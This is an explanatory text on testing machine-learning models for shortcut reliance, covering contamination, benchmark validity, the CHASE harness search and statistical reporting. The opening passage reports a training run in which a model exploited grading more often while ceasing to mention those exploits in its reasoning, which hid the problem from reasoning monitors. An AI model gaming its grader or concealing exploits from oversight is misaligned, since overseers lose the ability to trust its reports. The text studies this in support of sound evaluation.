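Training can also change the evidence a test relies on without removing the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for exploiting the grading accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

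During the run, features associated with such exploits became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, terms related to these exploits became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. If there were 100 exploits at first, 89 would be mentioned and 11 unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Mentioned exploits would have fallen by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled. The features are an indirect sign of exploits, so the true numbers may differ.

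In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned exploits about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Evaluators who test for a shortcut have a similar reason to score the model's answers and actions, because a model that stops writing "the hypothesis repeats the premise's words" may still be answering "entailment" on that basis.

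### Leaked items and private sets

When test items leak into the training data, often called *contamination*, a model that relies on a shortcut can look resistant to it. Suppose the training data contain 60 of a set's 100 cue-conflicting items, with the right answers, and the model has memorised them all. It will score 60% even if it follows the shortcut on the other 40.

The obvious defence is to keep the items private. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others showing that some models score higher on public mathematics tests than on equivalent private ones. Comparing the two scores can reveal contamination even when nobody can inspect the training data.

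Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong labels or new cues. It also doesn't stop developers from choosing models by their test score. A developer who submits 20 versions and keeps the best gets the same boost from luck without seeing any items. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the items there, so secrecy then depends on what the developer does with them.

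### Why fresh items may not be enough

Generating new items for every test prevents leaks, but a model may already have learned the generator's patterns. Clarke and colleagues suspect this has happened with CLadder's questions about cause and effect. To see how easily models learn these patterns, the researchers tested four models with public weights that had probably seen little or no CLadder data. The models scored between 52% and 64% on newly generated questions. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 solved examples, and above 94% after 16,000.

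The four models ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues think all four were picking up superficial patterns, because they would have expected larger differences if the models had been learning to reason about causes. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since an easy enough task could also produce similar learning curves.

Exposure to such patterns is hard to rule out. CLadder's 41,748 example questions are public, people have copied them to many websites, and more than 20 other studies have used CLadder data. Newer models do better on CLadder than older ones, and the best score above 90%. Better reasoning or more exposure to the examples could explain this trend.

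Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the generator and its questions private, as the organisers of one causal inference competition did. If a generator is already public, they recommend training a simple model on its output and reporting that model's score as a baseline. The baseline keeps evaluators from treating a score as impressive when surface patterns alone could produce it, but it cannot show which method a language model used.

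### Choosing models on ordinary data

A developer who doesn't use the counterexample set until the final test cannot tune a model to it, and must make all choices using ordinary validation data. Teney and colleagues discuss some researchers who worked this way and reported that such data was good enough for adjusting settings and deciding when to stop training.

Relying on the shortcut raises accuracy on ordinary data. In the VQA-CP results, accuracy on held-out training questions fell from 64.73% for plain UpDn to 59.28% with λ = 5 and 54.24% with λ = 12. A developer choosing between these three by ordinary accuracy would pick the model with no debiasing. Models that differ greatly in their reliance on a cue can also get almost identical scores on ordinary data, as the 100 copies of BERT did on MNLI.

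One compromise is to limit how much ordinary accuracy a method may lose, then choose the strongest setting within that limit. For example, a limit of six points would allow λ = 5 but not λ = 12. Another is to make a separate validation set of counterexamples, but if it is built the same way as the final test, a method that exploits that construction will do well on both.

### Searching for new counterexamples automatically

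Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bad Genius* that the test should change whenever the system under test improves. They work with agents, whose scores depend partly on the *harness*, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In their experiments, an AI coding agent called the Proposer repeatedly rewrites the harness to raise the benchmark score, while the model stays the same.

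Testing the new harness on unseen tasks will reveal a rule that applies to only one task, such as opening a particular file for a particular question, but not a rule that works throughout the benchmark. For example, in the US Treasury documents used in OfficeQA, 95.2% of the statements that give a unit, such as millions of dollars, come just before a table. If the harness instructs the model to look for units there, the model will do better on old and new OfficeQA tasks but may fail on documents with another layout.

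Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second agent, the Challenger, which looks for changes to the format that leave the tasks and answers intact. It tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Δ = (*R*(*H*) − *R*(*H*₀)) − (*R*′(*H*) − *R*′(*H*₀))

Here *H* is the new harness, *H*₀ is the original one, *R* is the score in the published format, and *R*′ is the score in the changed format. If the new harness gains 10 points in the published format but only 4 in the changed one, Δ is 6. Δ compares gains instead of scores because the changed format may be harder for every harness.

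Their method, called CHASE, repeats four steps:

1. The Proposer edits the harness to raise its score, but must keep most of its gain in every changed format found so far.
2. The Challenger searches for another change that removes as much of the gain as possible.
3. Programs check that the change preserves the tasks, answers and scoring, and the researchers' system tests the loss on fresh tasks.
4. If the loss is confirmed, the changed format joins the archive that limits the Proposer in the next round.

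Finally, the system selects the best harness that meets all these limits and tests it once on tasks not used in the search.

The clearest result comes from Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts. When those shortcuts were removed, CHASE scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve, an earlier method that relies on checks such as held-out tasks, scored 18.27%. On a set of real programming tasks, changing the layout of the task descriptions and the order of some tool output reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points, but reduced CHASE's only from 11.43 to 10.48.

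The programming result is weaker than it looks because it comes from 21 tasks. All four gains are whole multiples of 1/105, which is consistent with five attempts at each task. If so, HarnessEvolve lost a net five successful attempts out of 105 and CHASE lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

CHASE also needs people to decide which parts of the format the Challenger may change. CHASE can't find shortcuts in the parts they rule out, including the content of the tasks, and a failed search does not prove that no shortcut exists. Each format in the archive becomes a new target for the Proposer. A harness that does well in those formats has adapted to them, so a format not used in its development is a better test.

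## Combining tests and stating what they support

Running more tests does not always settle which method is best, because different tests can rank the methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods on several benchmarks. DFR, a debiasing method that retrains only a network's final layer, came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals and objects in different settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. The scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the negative correlation did not arise because one benchmark was too easy to separate the methods.

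Ye (2022) found a similar conflict in *OoD Bench* after dividing benchmarks into two groups by how test data differ from training data. Methods that were strong on one kind of difference had limitations on the other.

### What makes a benchmark valid

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious cues:

1. A model with standard training does much worse on some combinations of label and cue than on others. Otherwise, debiasing methods have nothing to fix.
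2. Different methods get different scores.
3. The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*.

Checking convergent validity requires a way to say how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues compare them by how much the spurious cue adds to the difficulty of the task. They train one model in the standard way and another with more weight on items from small groups, which penalises use of the cue. They then ask how much better the reweighted model predicts the right labels in the group where the cue does most harm:

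*K* = log(*P*(*Y* | *X*, *R*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, *E*))

Here *X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct labels in the worst test group, *R* is the reweighted model and *E* is the ordinary one. The fraction is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data. Suppose the ordinary model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a landbird over water, and the reweighted model gives it 0.8. The Bayes factor for that picture is 4, and its logarithm is about 1.39. A logarithm near zero means that penalising the cue makes little difference.

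A count of how often the cue and label occur together would miss part of this, because a network that takes only greyscale input cannot use colour as a shortcut, however well colour predicts the label. *K* also reflects how easily the model can learn the cue and how hard the intended rule is. *K* rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between background and bird in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

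The table gives results for some of the benchmarks. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
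| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests for reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. MNLI and Animals vs. Plants lacked only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues had built Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable spurious cue, so its failure supports their method.

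MNLI's failure is less certain. Bell and colleagues warn that *K* depends on the model, so values from image networks cannot be compared with values from language models. But their study had only two text datasets, so MNLI's score must depend on comparisons with image datasets. They also stress that they are criticising the use of MNLI for a purpose its creators did not intend, not the dataset itself.

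### Choosing the most similar benchmark

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating *K*, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method with the highest average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The rule gave the best result in five of the eight cases, including one tie.

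The differences were mostly small. On average, the rule scored about 0.3 points higher than choosing by all benchmarks and about 0.5 points lower than choosing by valid benchmarks. The loss came from MetaShift, where choosing by the closest benchmark selected a method that scored 72.3%, while choosing by the average over valid benchmarks selected one that scored 80.0%. These results support discarding invalid benchmarks more clearly than they support picking the closest one.

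Bell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All their checks need a label for the cue on every item, and errors in those labels distort *K*. A few outliers can inflate a standard deviation. Methods might also score similarly on a benchmark because they are all equally poor, though Bell and colleagues consider this unlikely. *K* was low for Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, so spurious cues may not be the main reason models perform poorly on it. A method chosen for its resistance to such cues might then not address the main cause of the errors.

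### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

There is also evidence that special tests are often unnecessary. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among more than 3,000 trained models, those that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on data from other sources too. The researchers plotted one accuracy against the other after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

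The points often fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a newly collected version of ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88% among pretrained models but only 54% among models trained from scratch. For slides of breast cancer tissue from a new hospital, the points showed hardly any pattern, and models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

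When models that are more accurate on ordinary data are also more accurate on new data, spurious cues seem to do little harm, because relying on such a cue should raise the first accuracy and lower the second. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks with this pattern do not test for that harm, because their new data do not change the cues in the necessary way.

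Suppose a model follows a cue on a share *s* of the items and otherwise uses the intended rule, which is right 85% of the time. If the cue is right on a share *c* of the items, whichever rule the model uses on them, the model's accuracy is *sc* + 0.85(1 − *s*).

| Share of items on which the model follows the cue | Ordinary data (cue right 95% of the time) | New data (cue right 90% of the time) | New data (cue right 50% of the time) |
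|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 50% |

If the cue is still right 90% of the time in the new data, heavier reliance on it raises both accuracies. An evaluator would see a rising line even though the models differ only in how much they use a shortcut. The line slopes downward once the cue is less reliable than the model's use of the intended rule, which is 85% reliable here. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives a similar condition, that the new data must reverse the cue or weaken it enough.

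As Lynch and colleagues point out, the satellite test images, for example, come from later years than the training images, but nobody chose them to reverse a spurious cue. A strong correlation on such data is good evidence about the effects of time but weak evidence about shortcut reliance.

One method can have higher ordinary accuracy than another but lower accuracy once the shortcut is reversed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. The experiments planted shortcuts in each of three text datasets in three different ways. Standard training had higher ordinary accuracy in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower accuracy in all nine after the shortcut was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

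### Failures inside a rising line

Better models can score higher on a benchmark overall and still do worse on many of its items. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such items with a program called OODSelect. It records which models get each new item right, then picks a set of items on which accuracy is as negatively correlated with ordinary accuracy as possible. The researchers checked each selection on models that had not been used to make it.

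For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them (77%). For photographs from one of the wildlife cameras in the study by Beery and colleagues, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on about a sixth of them. In PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, only about 6% of the items formed a group with a clearly negative correlation.

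The correlation was close to zero on the items that models got wrong most often, so these groups did not just contain the hardest items. But a negative correlation does not prove that a shortcut caused it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) shows that noy labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the usual relationship. For instance, if two hospitals classify borderline X-rays differently, a model that learns the first hospital's habits well will lose accuracy at the second. Salaudeen and colleagues found that their selected X-rays differed from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how many showed medical devices, but these differences do not identify the feature that misled the models.

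The two sides disagree mainly about what the data represent. Miller and colleagues sampled many changes that occur in practice, and they noted exceptions. Ordinary accuracy is a useful guide if a model will face only changes like those, but a model that will face data in which a cue fails needs a test with the same failure. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes such a case. In one set of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated, and those patients are the most important to identify.

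### A combined test plan

No single test covers all these possibilities, so evaluators should combine several kinds. The table applies a five-part plan to a model that detects collapsed lungs. The suspected cues are chest tubes and the small metal markers that hospitals place at the edge of an X-ray.

| Test | Example | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| One set per suspected cue | Collapsed lungs without tubes, and healed lungs with tubes still in place | Whether the model relies on that cue |
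| Items that cross two cues | Every combination of tube, marker and diagnosis | Whether the cues do more harm together |
| Cue-free set | X-rays with no tube and the marker cropped out | Whether the model can do the task without the listed cues |
| Fresh natural data | X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data | Whether accuracy holds up elsewhere |
| Search for unlisted cues | Errors from the other tests, sorted by scanner, age and so on | Which cues need their own sets |

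A test set for a single cue needs cue-aligned items for comparison, and these should be as difficult as the counterexamples. Difficulty is a particular concern with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a chest tube, so the X-rays without tubes may be harder to read. Radiologists' scores on both groups of X-rays would show how much of the gap in a model's scores comes from this difference in difficulty.

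Crossing cues matters because two cues together can lower accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects. With standard training on UrbanCars, the separate drops for an unusual background and an unusual object add up to 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 69.2 points when both were unusual. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) therefore reports the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label, background and object. With two labels, two cues that are each present or absent make eight groups, but five such cues make 64, or 6,400 items at 100 per group. An evaluator with many cues may therefore have to cross only the pairs most likely to occur together.

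A high score on the cue-free set shows that the model can do the task without the cues, but it may still rely on them when they are present. A low score suggests that its successes elsewhere may depend on the cues. Cropping can also make images look unnatural, so X-rays cropped to remove uninformative markers would be a useful control.

Ferrer and colleagues recommend testing on separately collected data that differs from the training data as much as the data in actual use will. If the conditions of use are unpredictable, they suggest testing in a range of conditions to see how much performance varies. Testing at several new hospitals is therefore much more informative than testing at one.

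New data can also contain the same shortcuts as the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked reading models trained on SQuAD by their reliance on five known shortcuts and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on other datasets. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.75 for NewsQA but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SQuAD's own ordinary test matched the shortcut ranking more closely than the last two, with a τ of 0.70.

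One likely reason is that the datasets share cues. A model trained on SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD's ordinary test, though, because the researchers used questions from that test to measure reliance. Their result is still a good reason to count the suspected cues in any new dataset before treating it as independent evidence.

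The search for unlisted cues has no clear stopping point. Partial-input baselines and sorted errors are good first steps because they take little effort. For speech, Ferrer and colleagues add a baseline model that predicts the label from only the speaker's age, gender and accent, and the same idea works for patients. OODSelect can search without a list of cues, but it takes a lot of compute, since the X-ray analysis alone used 1,800 models. Each cue found needs its own counterexample set, and the final report should state where the evaluators looked. After any attempt to remove a cue, they should repeat all the tests, because the model may have switched to another cue.

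### Why an average can hide a failure

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on five counterexample sets, one for each of five cues. The first model scores 95% on four sets and 20% on the fifth, and the second scores 80% on all five. Both average 80%, but the first depends heavily on one cue, while the second makes errors on every set. If the evaluator adds a sixth set on which the first model scores 95% and the second scores 80%, the first model's average rises to 82.5% and the second's stays at 80%. The first model now ranks higher only because of the choice of tests.

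An average makes more sense when the tests measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, where scores on several benchmarks should rise and fall together if they all measure that ability. Scores on test sets for unrelated cues need not move together. A model can rely on hospital markers without relying on chest tubes at all, and a good score for tubes does not make up for a bad one for markers.

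In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers and other models on unfamiliar kinds of data and found that average accuracy was a poor guide to how well a method would generalise. They propose a measure that combines the worst score with a gap. Because worst scores are noisy, such a measure should accompany the separate scores and their intervals, not replace them.

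Writers can also overstate what averages hide. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on OODSelect, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The OODSelect paper gives similar percentages for the largest groups with a correlation of −0.3 or below. Models with better averages tend to do worse in such groups, but the best average model isn't necessarily the worst there.

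### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Even a full set of separate scores can mislead if their names describe something broader than the tests measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. A set of 400 X-rays with misleading chest tubes may have high construct validity as a test of reliance on chest tubes but very little as a test of "robustness".

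For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who judged the same paper agreed only moderately.

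Their recommendations suit counterexample sets well. They recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, stating what the test leaves out, testing the phenomenon's parts separately, and controlling for unrelated skills, such as following a required output format. They also warn about unrepresentative items. For example, problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger ones.

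An evaluator can check whether a counterexample set measures reliance on the cue it is named for by building a second set for the same cue in a different way. For chest tubes, one set could use natural X-rays and the other X-rays from which an editor has erased the tube. If models that do badly on one set do well on the other, at least one set measures something besides reliance on tubes.

### A sample report

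Suppose a developer tests a model on the collapsed-lung task. Every image comes from a different patient. For the marker set, the evaluator replaced the original markers with randomly assigned ones, so the images with helpful and misleading markers are equally difficult on average. Radiologists scored about the same on both halves of the tube set.

| Test | Score | Comparison | Difference, with 95% interval |
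|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, 2,000 images | 94% | – | – |
| Misleading tube, 400 images | 90% | 93% on 400 images where the tube is a correct cue | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Misleading marker, 400 images | 71% | 96% on 400 images where the marker is a correct cue | 25 points (20 to 30) |
| New hospital, 1,000 images | 88% | 94% on the ordinary test | 6 points (4 to 8) |

The strongest claim these scores support is roughly: "On images like those tested, the model relies on hospital markers, and its accuracy is 20 to 30 points lower when they mislead than when they help. We found no clear reliance on chest tubes, but our test was too small to rule out a gap of up to about 7 points."

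The scores do not support the claim that "the model uses no shortcut except the marker". The developer tested only two cues, and the six-point drop at the new hospital has no explanation yet. The drop could come from that hospital's markers, an unlisted cue, different scanners or sicker patients.

They also do not support the claim that "the model is 88% accurate at new hospitals". The 1,000 images give a fairly precise estimate of accuracy at one hospital, between 86% and 90%, but they do not measure how much accuracy varies between hospitals, so accuracy at the next hospital could easily fall outside that range. The average of the four scores, 86%, measures neither the marker problem nor the model's accuracy at any hospital.

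### What zero failures can show

Suppose the developer retrains the model to ignore markers, then shows it 300 new X-rays, each in two versions with different markers. The model fails on an X-ray if changing the marker changes its answer. It fails on none of the 300, but its true failure rate may still be above zero.

If the true rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

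*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model passes all 300 items, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. For *n* items without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

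With a limit of 1%, a hospital that takes 50,000 similar X-rays a year could still see up to about 500 answers change because of the marker. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If the 300 images came from only 30 patients, and the model always treated a patient's ten images alike, they would count as 30 observations and the limit would be about 10%.

The limit applies only to X-rays like the 300 tested, with markers like those the evaluator used. It does not cover how often the answer changes because of a marker with a different shape or position, or because of a chest tube.
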